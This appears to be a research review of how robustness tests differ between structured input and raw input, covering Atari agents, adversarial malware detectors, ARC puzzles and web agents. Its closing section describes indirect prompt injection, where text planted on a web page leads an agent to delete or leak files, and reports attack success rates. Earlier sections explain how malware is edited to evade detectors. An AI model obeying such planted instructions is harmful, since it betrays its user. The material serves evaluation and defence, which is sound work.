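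More training did not make the pixel agents robust. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues trained theirs for 200 million frames, five times as many as in the masking study. In Boxing, new colours still reduced the pixel agent's score from 99 to −1, while two agents given symbolic object data kept their scores of 87 and 51. In Breakout, the longer-trained pixel agent scored 391, compared with 148 for the earlier one under the same test settings, but it was no more robust. With a redder paddle and ball, it scored 4, compared with 36 for the earlier agent. The two agents may have differed in their networks as well as their training.

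### Shortcuts that survive a change of input

Object agents had no such consistent advantage when the rules changed. Stopping all the cars in Freeway makes the road trivial to cross, yet the vector agent never got across and the other two rarely did. Their policies apparently depended on the traffic moving in its usual pattern, which an agent can learn from positions as easily as from pixels. Ms. Pac-Man agents failed similarly on an unfamiliar maze, where the pixel agent lost 95% of its score and the agents given planes and vectors each lost 96%.

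The best-understood shortcut is in Pong. Because the opponent follows the ball, the height of its paddle is a good clue to the height of the ball, and an agent can win by watching the paddle. When the opponent was made lazy, so that its paddle was no longer a good clue, the vector agent lost every point, with a 95% interval of −21 to −21. It did almost as badly when the opponent was hidden. An object list gives the opponent's height directly as a number, which may make this shortcut particularly easy to learn.

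The masks and planes held up much better. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that once the background is removed, convolutional networks favour relationships between nearby things, such as the ball and the paddle it bounces off. This can only partly explain the result, because the pixel agent has the same bias towards nearby things, and the ball and paddles in its image are just as close together. Chance may also play a part. The interval for planes runs from −1 to 20, which probably means some training runs learned the shortcut and others didn't.

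The Pong transfer gap is therefore +16.8 or −16.6, depending on which structured input one chooses, although the undisturbed scores are identical at 21. When the test randomly repeats the agent's previous action, a common way of adding noise to Atari games, the gaps are +21.5 and −14.1.

In River Raid, the player flies a jet between two riverbanks, which the mask and plane inputs leave out. This did no harm in the original game, because the agents could memorize the river. When the river became a straight channel, the agent given planes lost 63% of its score. The pixel agent lost only 15%, because it could see the banks. A tester who had only the object agents would have overestimated how fragile the pixel agent was.

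Blüml, Tatai and colleagues reached a similar overall conclusion using 15 modified games. Colour changes had very little effect on the symbolic agents, but most gameplay changes caused large losses for every kind of object agent. Agents that chose their actions with decision trees coped best, losing less than 30% in 9 of the games. This support is only partly independent because they took the mask and plane agents from the masking study, and their pixel agent had the advantage of longer training.

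### The same objects described differently

The form of the object list can matter as much as the choice between objects and pixels. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) gave agents either each object's position on the screen or its position relative to an anchor, usually the player's own character. In the relative version, the agent receives **p**ᵢ − **p**ₐ, where **p**ᵢ is the position of object *i* and **p**ₐ is the position of the anchor. Shifting every position by the same amount leaves this difference unchanged, so moving the whole picture a few pixels to the left does not affect a policy that uses it.

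The agents trained on 13 games, with five runs each. The simple network in the table takes the objects as a fixed list, while the transformer takes them as an unordered set.

| Agent | Score (random play = 0, human = 1) | Loss on HackAtari versions | Loss when the picture shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |
| Objects, screen positions, simple network | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Objects, relative positions, simple network | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
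| Objects, screen positions, transformer | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Objects, relative positions, transformer | 1.10 | 4% | about 1% |

On the HackAtari versions, the transfer gap between pixels and objects is −55 percentage points for the simple network with screen positions and +3 for the transformer with relative positions. It is hard to conclude from these results that object input by itself makes an agent more or less robust.

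The pixel agent's loss of 7% looks surprisingly small given the results in Boxing and Pong, perhaps partly because of how it was measured. Derstroff and colleagues calculate the share of the score that an agent keeps, counting from the lowest possible score, and average only the middle half of the results. Up to a quarter of the results could be total failures without affecting that average. The mix of modified games also differs from that in the earlier studies, and a set with more colour changes would favour the object agents.

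Derstroff and colleagues also shuffled the order of the object list. The simple networks lost between 85% and 93% of their scores, and the transformers lost nothing. The test could not be run on pixel agents because no change in the game corresponds to reordering the list. Shuffling is not a realizable perturbation by the definition used so far, but an imperfect parser could produce it by listing the same objects in a different order from one frame to the next.

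### Errors that a learned extractor would add

All these object agents had a nearly perfect parser. Delfosse and colleagues compared OCAtari's memory method with SPOC and SPACE, two neural networks that learn to find objects in images. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that are reported. Over seven games, the memory method averaged 93.9, SPOC 77.3 and SPACE 31.5. Some of the memory method's apparent errors were correct detections, because the reference was the colour-based method, which cannot detect hidden objects.

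A deployed agent would have no access to the game's memory, so its extractor would have to find objects in the image. Recolouring might then impair the extractor as it did the pixel agents. OCAtari's own colour-based method would presumably miss black cars in Freeway, since it finds cars by their original colours. The object agent's policy would still not depend on colour, but the cars would be missing from its input as it moved the chicken across the road.

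Derstroff and colleagues assume a perfect extractor throughout and call for research on how detection quality affects object-based agents. Measuring this effect would require giving one policy object lists from two sources, as Renz and colleagues did with PlanT, and repeating the test under each disturbance. The Atari comparisons use separately trained policies, so they cannot isolate the effect of extractor errors from differences in what the policies learned.

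Atari scenes are also much simpler than street scenes. Their objects are small patches of fixed colours, seen from a fixed viewpoint, and most games contain only a few kinds. This should make objects easier to extract than in driving, although Delfosse and colleagues note that neural networks still have trouble detecting objects made of so few pixels.

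## Malware detectors tested on feature vectors and on working programs

The Atari agents relied on a nearly perfect object extractor that a deployed agent would not have. Malware detectors, which decide whether a program or document is malicious, use the same extractor in deployment as in the laboratory. It produces the same numbers every time for an unaltered file, so the level gap is zero and the transfer gap reduces to *S*₁ − *R*₁, the difference between the two disturbed scores. The disturbance is a deliberate change that an attacker makes to a malicious file so that the detector will classify it as harmless.

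### From a program to a feature vector

Most malware detectors use an extractor to turn a program into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describe the program's properties, and then classify that vector. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, checks each app against a long list of permissions, web addresses, screens, background services and other components, and enters 1 for each one the app contains and 0 for each one it lacks. It multiplies every entry by a weight, adds up the results and flags the app if the total is high enough.

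Researchers call the set of all possible programs the problem space and the set of all possible vectors the feature space. They test in feature space by changing numbers in the vector and checking whether the detector's classification changes. To test in problem space, they change the program, check that it still works and extract the features again.

Changing the feature vector takes much less time and work than changing the program. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed both methods on Windows malware. Altering a vector took 0.002 seconds and altering a working program took 45 seconds, about 22,650 times as long. The slower method also requires an isolated machine on which to run the malware, and somebody has to write edits that don't break the program.

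The faster method, altering feature vectors directly, comes from image recognition, where it causes few problems. An attacker can change each pixel independently, and nearly every result is still an image. In other fields, many altered feature vectors do not correspond to any real object. Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example from network traffic, where the features include the number of connections, the number of bytes and the number of bytes per connection. If a test changes only one of these, it describes traffic that cannot exist.

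### Realizable perturbations in full

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the extractor as a function *φ*, which turns a program *z* into a vector *x* = *φ*(*z*). For software, *φ* usually has no inverse, because different programs can have the same vector and some vectors belong to no program. An attacker who has found a vector that fools the detector may therefore have no way to build a matching program.

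An attacker therefore has to apply an edit *T* to the program itself. Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic edit:

- The attacker must be able to make it. Someone without the source code may be able to add parts to a program but not remove them.
- The program must still do what it did before, which for malware includes the harm.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
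- The edit must survive routine processing, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

A perturbation *δ* is realizable for the program *z* if some edit *T* meets all four conditions and *φ*(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *δ*. Whether a perturbation is realizable depends on the program and the attacker's abilities as well as on the vector.

If a test on feature vectors allows changes that no realistic edit to a program can produce, it can report failures that would never happen. The same test can also miss real failures if it excludes changes that realistic edits can produce.

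### Two small detectors

Suppose a detector for ransomware (malware that encrypts the victim's files and demands payment) scores programs on three features. Calling the system's encryption functions adds 4 to the score, naming no publisher adds 1, and including a help page subtracts 1. The detector flags any program that scores 3 or more, so it flags a ransomware program with only the first two features, which scores 4 + 1 = 5.

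If a vector test can change any feature, it can evade this detector by setting the encryption feature to 0, which lowers the score to 1. But this program needs those functions to encrypt anything, so the altered vector describes ransomware that no longer works. An attacker who keeps the encryption can add a publisher's name and a help page, but this only lowers the score to 4 − 1 = 3, and the detector still flags the program. The vector test therefore underestimates the detector's robustness, since no working version of the program escapes detection.

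Another detector uses ten features. Five are common in malware and have a weight of 1 each, and five are common in ordinary apps and weigh −1 each. It flags any app that scores 1 or more. A malicious app with all five suspicious features and none of the ordinary ones scores 5. Changing any one feature lowers the score to 4, so the detector passes a vector test that allows one change.

Now suppose the attacker adds a map to the app. The map adds a web address, a permission, a screen, a background service and a text label, which are the five ordinary features. This single edit lowers the score from 5 to 0, so the detector lets the app through. Here the vector test overestimates the detector's robustness.

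If the attacker only wanted the web address, the other four changes are what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. They write the result of a real edit as *φ*(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *δ* + *η*, where *δ* is the intended change and *η* the side effects. In this example the side effects help the attacker, but a component that also added suspicious features could raise the score. The same addition can have different side effects in different programs, so an app that already had the permission would gain only four features from the map.

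Pierazzi and colleagues proved two theorems about when a vector test can be trusted. Under the first, a working evasive program can exist only if an evasive vector exists within the limits that the real constraints place on features. Under the second, an evasive vector guarantees an evasive program if realistic edits can produce every permitted change to the vector. Passing the vector test therefore proves robustness if the set *V* contains all of *W*, and the two tests agree if *V* and *W* are the same.

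A working program evades the ten-feature detector, although the vector test found nothing. This does not contradict the first theorem, because the test allowed only one change, while the real constraints allow five at once. With a limit of five, the vector test would have found the problem.

Sec-SVM is a version of the Android malware detector DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Pierazzi and colleagues trained both detectors on a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps, then altered the malicious apps that each had caught, 5,330 for DREBIN and 4,108 for Sec-SVM. Their edits only added code and were designed to leave the app's behaviour unchanged. For both detectors, they produced a version of every app that evaded the detector, except for apps on which their editing software crashed.

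Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading DREBIN. Yet Pierazzi and colleagues found little difference in general statistics between the apps altered to evade each detector. They conclude that counting changed features, as the original evaluation of Sec-SVM did, overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness.

### Training on vectors and testing on PDF files

Vector attacks are also used to train detectors. In adversarial training, researchers attack a detector, add the successful examples to the training data with the correct label, and retrain the detector. If no program could have those vectors, the detector may learn to resist attacks that cannot happen in practice instead of those that can.

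*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tests four detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and its successor Hidost use a file's structure, meaning the paths that link the objects inside it. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata such as the file's size and how often certain keywords occur. One version keeps the numerical values, and the other records only whether each is zero.

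For the real attack, Tong and colleagues used EvadeML, an automated search that edits PDF files and runs them in a sandbox (an isolated test system) to check that they still behave maliciously. Their vector attack looked for a vector *x* that minimized

*f*(*x*) + *λ*‖*x* − *x*ₘ‖²

where *f* is the detector's maliciousness score, *x*ₘ is the vector of the original malware and *λ* sets the penalty for moving away from it. They repeated the attack and the training in rounds, then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files that they had kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of these files for which EvadeML failed to find an evasive version.

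| Detector | No adversarial training | Trained on vector attacks | Trained on vector attacks, conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, zero or non-zero | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Training on vectors was enough for PDFRate, but about a third of the real attacks still evaded SL2013 and Hidost. To close this gap, Tong and colleagues identified conserved features. A feature is conserved if removing it alone stops the malware from working, as with the encryption functions in the ransomware example. SL2013 had 8 conserved features out of 6,087, and Hidost had 7 out of 961. When the vector attack could not change these features, training against it raised robustness to 87% for SL2013 and 100% for Hidost.

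Ordinary statistics would not have found the conserved features, because some, such as the path to a document's pages, also appear in harmless files. When Tong and colleagues trained a simple model to pick the eight features that best distinguished malicious files from harmless ones, only three of its choices were conserved. Expert judgement gave mixed results. Fixing only the JavaScript features, the obvious candidates, made SL2013 100% robust but Hidost only 53% robust.

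Keeping the conserved features fixed also reduced the false alarms that came with training on vectors. A plausible reason is that an unrestricted vector attack creates "malware" with its essential parts missing. Those vectors can resemble harmless files, and a detector trained to flag them will flag some harmless files too.

PDFRate's results are harder to explain. It withstood EvadeML on 2% of files when its 135 features had numerical values. When the same features recorded only zero or non-zero, it withstood the attack on all files without any special training. This small change to the extractor did as much for robustness as any of the training methods.

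Training on a real attack has a weakness of its own, because one attack covers only part of *W*. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML failed completely against MalGAN, an attack that adds features found in harmless files. Those trained on vectors with conserved features fixed withstood it every time. (The evidence is slightly indirect, since MalGAN produced vectors rather than PDF files, but Tong and colleagues argue that its additions would be easy to make in a real file.)

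Another test exploited a bug that made PDFRate's extractor overlook important parts of a file. The numerical version trained on EvadeML withstood only 30% of these attacks, while the one trained on vectors withstood all of them. A vector test skips the extractor, so it would not normally reveal such a bug.

### More examples and other kinds of data

Vector attacks run so fast that a defender could try to make up for their poor realism by generating more examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this idea on malware, network traffic and text. In each domain, they hardened a model with examples from either a fast, unrealistic attack or a realistic one, then measured its accuracy against the realistic attack.

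| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

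For malware, none of the three vector attacks made a useful difference, and raising the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not help. One attack satisfied every rule about the features that Dyrmishi and colleagues could write down, but it did no better than the same attack without the rules.

Training on unrealistic examples worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnet traffic (the network activity of hijacked computers). For text, it gave some protection, but less than training on realistic examples, even with four times as much training.

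Only the malware task compares altered vectors with altered programs. The realistic botnet attack follows the known rules of network traffic but still changes vectors, so the perfect scores do not show that the detector would withstand altered traffic. Both attacks in the text task change the text itself, the unrealistic one by introducing misspellings and the realistic one by replacing words with synonyms.

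To explain why the results vary, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction and size of the changes. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They measured size by dividing the distance an example moved by its distance from the nearest genuine example of the class the attacker wanted to imitate.

In the botnet data, the realistic and unrealistic changes had similarities of 0.88 to 0.97, and both attacks mainly changed one feature, the number of bytes sent through a particular port. In two of the text datasets, the similarities were about 0.9 and the changes were nearly equal in size, but the misspelled examples covered a smaller range than the ones with synonyms.

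For malware, the similarity was only 0.39. The average size of the changes was 0.02 or less for the vector attacks and 42 for the real one. The published table gives a standard deviation of 0 for the real attack and 629 for a vector attack with a mean of 0.02. These two entries have probably been swapped, so a few extreme files may account for much of the average of 42. The real attack changed 266 features in every file. One vector attack made tiny changes to nearly all of the 24,222 features, and the other two changed only those that describe how often each byte value occurs.

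The vector attacks on the malware detector therefore left out large combined changes, much as they did with the ten-feature detector. Generating more examples of the same small changes could not add these larger changes. The rules could not add them either, because they only remove impossible changes from *V*.

Tong and colleagues did see a benefit from adversarial training on feature vectors, and differences in method may partly explain why their result differed from that of Dyrmishi and colleagues. Tong and colleagues repeatedly attacked and retrained their detectors, while Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained their malware detector on a single batch of examples. Most of the features in Tong and colleagues' detectors could also only be 0 or 1, so even a single change was a large one.

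### Training on changes that a program could make

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Pierazzi, have since tried to train a detector on the right changes without the work of editing programs. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, they worked on a component of a widely used commercial antivirus product. The component reads a report of what a program did when it ran in a sandbox, including the files it opened, the system settings it changed and the functions it called.

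Tsingenopoulos and colleagues first worked out which changes to a report an altered program could cause. They allowed adding entries of every kind and replacing most existing ones, but not removing any, since that would generally require the source code. A reinforcement learning agent then searched for combinations of these changes that fooled the detector. After 15 rounds of attack and retraining, they trained a new attacking agent from scratch to see whether any weaknesses remained.

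With up to 1,000 changes per report, about the number of entries in an average report, the attack succeeded against the original detector 73.8% of the time. Conventional training on vector changes reduced this only to 72.2%, but training on feasible changes reduced it to 0%. With up to 2,000 changes, the success rates were, in the same order, 80.2%, 71.8% and 1.6%. Accuracy on unaltered files stayed at about 99%.

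But they made almost all of these changes to the reports rather than to the programs. Producing and running every altered program would have taken an estimated 7 years, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. They confirmed on a handful of programs that such changes were possible and did not break the malware. The test therefore still uses structured input, but with a *V* that they designed to match *W*.

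The 0% result depends on the quality of that match. The new agent could make only the kinds of change that the detector had trained on, and Tong and colleagues' experience with MalGAN suggests that other kinds might succeed. The malware also came from only three families and ran without a network connection.

### Detectors that added code cannot fool

Another approach is to design the detector so that the changes an attacker can make don't help evade it. The ten-feature detector failed because its five ordinary features lowered the score. If it ignored them, the malicious app would still score 5 after the attacker added the map or any number of other components. A detector whose score never falls when a feature increases is called monotonic.

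Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, consider an attacker whose edits cannot lower any feature. If such edits turn program *P* into *P*′, then *φ*(*P*) ≤ *φ*(*P*′), and a monotonic detector *f* gives *f*(*φ*(*P*)) ≤ *f*(*φ*(*P*′)). So if *P* scores high enough to be flagged, *P*′ does too, however many edits the attacker makes. Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one that works on suitably transformed features.

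The guarantee requires monotonic features as well as a monotonic detector. EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes the proportion of each byte value in a file. An attacker who cannot remove a byte can still lower its proportion by adding others. To avoid this, Gimenez and colleagues hand-picked 40 features that are hard to reduce, such as the number of sections in a program.

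They then ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught. The robustness figures below are the percentage of samples for which every attack failed. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a detector separates unaltered malware from harmless programs. An AUC of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
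| Monotonic network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| Monotonic network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER, recombined | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Random forest | EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest | EMBER, fragile features removed | 95.2% | 100% |

The monotonic network with hand-picked features was perfectly robust but detected malware poorly. It could not use any feature as evidence that a program was harmless, and its AUC of 69% is probably too low for practical use. With EMBER, the same kind of network was easier to fool than an ordinary random forest, which combines many decision trees.

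Gimenez and colleagues propose ERDALT, a method that tries to learn monotonic features from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent one, the count for the first falls and the count for the second rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT adds a linear layer *L* that can learn such combinations, and trains it so that *L*(*δ*) ≥ 0 for every change *δ* to the feature vector seen in the examples. A series of these changes alters the vector by *δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + … and the layer's output by *L*(*δ*₁) + *L*(*δ*₂) + …, which cannot be negative. A monotonic network then turns the layer's output into a score.

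This argument depends on the possible edits producing a limited set of changes to the vector, all known during training. The side effects described by Pierazzi and colleagues make that doubtful, since the same addition can change different programs in different ways. For example, adding a fixed amount of text shifts the byte proportions in EMBER more for a small file than for a large one. Gimenez and colleagues accordingly describe ERDALT as empirically robust, not certified.

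In their own results, a simpler method did slightly better on both measures. They removed every EMBER feature that any of the example attacks had lowered, then trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. It withstood every attack and had an AUC of 95.2%. However, each attack had only 60 seconds to succeed, and the robustness is not guaranteed because a random forest is not monotonic.

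## Puzzle grids and web pages given as text or as images

A malware detector relies on a separate program to turn each file into numbers, but many language models now accept images as well as text, so they can do their own parsing. Researchers can therefore give one model the same content in both formats, whereas the Atari comparison of object positions with pixels needed a separately trained agent for each input. Researchers have run such tests with coloured-grid puzzles and web pages.

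### One grid in two formats

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Suppose the rule is to remove the highest and the lowest shape. The new grid might look like this, as an array of numbers on the left and as a picture on the right:

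```
0 2 2 0      ⬛🟥🟥⬛
0 0 0 0      ⬛⬛⬛⬛
4 4 0 0      🟨🟨⬛⬛
0 0 0 0      ⬛⬛⬛⬛
0 0 1 1      ⬛⬛🟦🟦
```

Each number stands for a colour (0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 4 for yellow), so anyone can convert one version into the other without loss. The correct answer leaves only the yellow shape.

The array is structured input, but it is only partly parsed. It gives the colour of every cell, but the solver still has to group the cells into shapes. It also represents colours as numbers, which adds an order that the picture lacks. A solver given the array could keep the yellow shape just because 4 is the largest number in the grid. This shortcut works here but would fail if the same shapes came in different colours.

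### Right answers and right rules

ConceptARC is a set of 480 easier tasks in the same format, each built around one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models on these tasks: OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). The models had one attempt at each task as text and one as an image, both with and without the option of running Python code. A grid with any wrong cell counted as wrong.

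| Correct grids | Text | Image | Text, with Python | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 55.0% | 6.9% |

In an earlier study, people who solved the same tasks from pictures got 73% right. The model o3 did slightly better when given text. All three models failed on more than 94% of the tasks when given pictures and no Python, so their accuracy was 55 to 72 points lower than with text.

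Part of the gap may come from how the models had to answer. They wrote every answer as an array of numbers, even when they received pictures, so they had to translate colours into numbers as well as solve the puzzle. The human participants used a graphical editor. The results are also old for this field, and later models may read grids much better.

Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule in words and graded the answers by hand. They called a rule "intended" if it used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, "unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. Keeping the largest number in the grid above would be an unintended rule. Gemini proposed a similar rule for a real puzzle about removing the top and bottom shapes, which was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and delete the first two. Grading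 such rules takes some judgement, but when four graders independently classified 192 of them, pairs of graders agreed on 85% on average.

When o3 received the puzzles as text, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, so its score on text overstates how well it grasped the concepts. The figure for people was about 7%, but this is less certain because the graders could not classify 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids.

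When the puzzles are given as images, the share of tasks with a correct grid understates how often the models find the intended rule. The next table compares the two rates when the models could use Python. The rule figures for text are calculated from the published breakdown of correct and incorrect grids.

| | Correct grid, text | Correct grid, image | Level gap | Intended rule, text | Intended rule, image | Level gap |
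|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 46.4 | 57.3% | 40.0% | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 54.6 | 46.0% | 23.5% | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 48.1 | 57.5% | 14.4% | 43.1 |

For o3 and Gemini, more than half of the gap between text and picture scores disappears when we score the rule instead of the grid. These two models often found the rule from a picture but then produced the wrong grid. This happened even more without Python, when o3 stated the intended rule on about 30% of the picture tasks but got only 5.6% of the grids right. Claude's gap hardly changed, so its problems with pictures began before it tried to produce the grid.

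### Finding the fault inside one model

In a cascade, an engineer can look for the fault by comparing the parser's output *ŝ* with the true state *s*. A language model that reads a picture has no separate parser output to inspect, but the rule it states can partly substitute for one. If the rule is right and the answer grid is wrong, the model has probably understood the puzzle, and the error could lie in reading the new grid, carrying out the rule or writing down the answer.

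Much of the evidence from ConceptARC suggests that models' errors on images come from misreading the grids. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or a slightly misplaced shape, in 49% of o3's picture tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. The models' grids still matched their stated rules in more than 90% of cases, which suggests that the models applied their rules consistently to grids they had misread.

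More reasoning did not help o3 with pictures, where it scored 6.7% at its low setting and 5.6% at its medium one. Python did help, probably because o3 could use image-processing libraries to read the cells, in effect adding a parser. On text, more reasoning raised o3's score from 68.3% to 77.1%, and Python made little difference. This pattern would be expected if o3's main weakness with pictures was perception, but Claude and Gemini gained less than 2 points from Python on pictures, so the evidence for this comes largely from one model.

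Writing out the answer is difficult too. When given pictures and allowed to use Python, o3 came closest to human scores on the counting tasks (53% against 61%), where the answer is often a single row or column. It did far worse on tasks that involve deleting stray cells and copying out the rest of the grid (23% against 89%). o3 also had its lowest text score on those tasks, 47%, so the use of pictures cannot be the only cause of the poor results.

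*EasyARC* (Unsal and Akkus, 2025) reports errors that misreading the test grid cannot explain. The models first tried scored close to zero on ARC puzzles given only as images, so Unsal and Akkus designed simpler puzzles, with the examples as an image and the test grid as text. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), handled some of these, while the others scored below 20%. Some models correctly stated that a diagonal line should pass through the marked cell but drew it somewhere else, even though the text gave that cell's position.

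One of the models, QVQ-72B-Preview (December 2024), tended to transcribe the pictures into text and then solve the puzzle from the transcript. Such a model behaves much like a cascade, even though a single network performs both steps.

### Pictures for the rule, text for the answer

In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) split each of 400 ARC puzzles into two steps, finding the rule and applying it, and had the same model do both. They changed the format between the steps to find the source of the errors. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

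| | Text, in one step | Rule from text, applied in text | Rule from pictures, applied in text | Rule from pictures, applied in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 8.25 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 35.0 | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 42.25 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

(The paper's prose puts two of Gemini's scores 2 points higher than its table does, which does not change the pattern.)

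Using raw images instead of text raised the scores by 3 to 3.5 points for finding the rule but lowered them by 7 to 20.5 points for applying it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that each format makes some information harder for models to pick up. In a text array, two cells that touch vertically can be dozens of characters apart, so shapes that are obvious in a picture become hard to notice. In a picture of a large grid, models confuse a cell with its neighbours, which matters little for spotting a symmetry but leads to wrong answers when every cell has to be right.

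Their finding about rules seems to conflict with ConceptARC, where all three models stated the intended rule less often from pictures than from text. This may be because Zhang and colleagues gave the models the examples again as text in the second step, so a model could fix a vague rule before applying it. The gain is also small (12 to 14 puzzles out of 400), although it appeared in all three models.

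The size of the level gap seems to depend a good deal on how researchers present the pictures. On ConceptARC, o4-mini solved 8.1% of the picture tasks without Python. It scored 25.0% when Zhang and colleagues used pictures in both steps, even though their puzzles are supposed to be harder. Stating the rule first may have helped, or Zhang and colleagues may have drawn the grids more legibly.

Zhang and colleagues also added a check that uses both formats. A program draws the model's text answer as a picture, the model judges whether it fits the examples, and if it doesn't, the model tries again in text. With this check and the split into two steps, GPT-4o's score rose from 8.25% to 14.5%, Gemini's from 35.0% to 42.25% and o4-mini's from 42.25% to 46.75%, but Qwen3-VL-235B's (September 2025) rose only from 20.25% to 22.25%. Changing format for the check seems to matter, since o4-mini gained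 2.5 points from three rounds of checking against pictures and 1 point from three rounds in text.

This method would not work directly on a photograph of a grid, because its second step needs an exact array. A parser would first have to read every cell correctly, and the models' failures with pictures suggest that they could not do this themselves.

### A disturbance that exists only in text

These puzzle results are all level gaps. Beger and colleagues also tested a disturbance that applies only to the array, replacing the ten digits with ten symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0. On the public ARC puzzles, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23% to about 15%, averaged over two runs.

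The puzzles had not changed, and the symbol for each colour is arbitrary. Beger and colleagues think the model became too used to the standard digits while training on ARC tasks. Some symbols may also be harder for a language model to tell apart. Either way, the structured version has a weakness that the picture lacks, because the picture contains no digits. The closest equivalent test for pictures would be to swap the colours, as HackAtari does with its cars and boxers. Running both tests on one model would show whether it depends more on familiar digits or on familiar colours.

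### What an accessibility tree contains

Web pages make it easier to apply the same disturbance in both formats. A web agent, a language model that operates a browser for its user, can receive a page as a screenshot, as an accessibility tree or as both. Browsers and operating systems build accessibility trees for screen readers, the programs that read a screen aloud to blind users. The tree for a calendar invitation might include these lines:

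```
heading "Team lunch"
text "Friday 12:30, second floor"
button "Accept"
button "Decline"
checkbox "Remind me" (checked)
```

Each line of the tree gives an element's role, name and, where relevant, state. The tree generally leaves out colours, fonts and most of the layout, so the lines for a large green Accept button and a small grey Decline button look alike. It also leaves out the content of photos and charts unless somebody wrote a description, and an unlabelled icon may appear as a button with no name. But it can include text that the screenshot misses because it is further down the page.

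The tree is often available to a deployed agent, unlike a simulator's object list, because the browser builds the tree from the page's code. But Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *RedTeamCUA* that some real applications do not provide one.

### Planted instructions

Anyone whose comment or message appears on a web page can use it to give instructions to an agent that later reads the page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. They measure it by the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, whether or not it also does what its user asked.

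Without the planted text, an agent has no reason to carry out the attacker's request, so the attack success rate should be about zero. The rate with the planted text can therefore be used as the robustness drop, and the transfer gap is the rate with screenshots minus the rate with trees.

Liao and colleagues built a virtual desktop connected to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. They paired each of 9 ordinary tasks with each of 24 harmful goals, such as deleting or leaking files, and made four variants of each pair, for 864 cases. The agents started on the page with the planted text and had three attempts. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of them. The table shows the results when the agents received the accessibility tree in addition to the screenshot.

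| Agent | Attack success, screenshot | Attack success, screenshot and tree | User's task done, screenshot | User's task done, screenshot and tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 66.2% | 54.2% | 80.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 41.4% | 33.0% | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 39.3% | 33.5% | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 16.4% | 77.2% | 66.7% |
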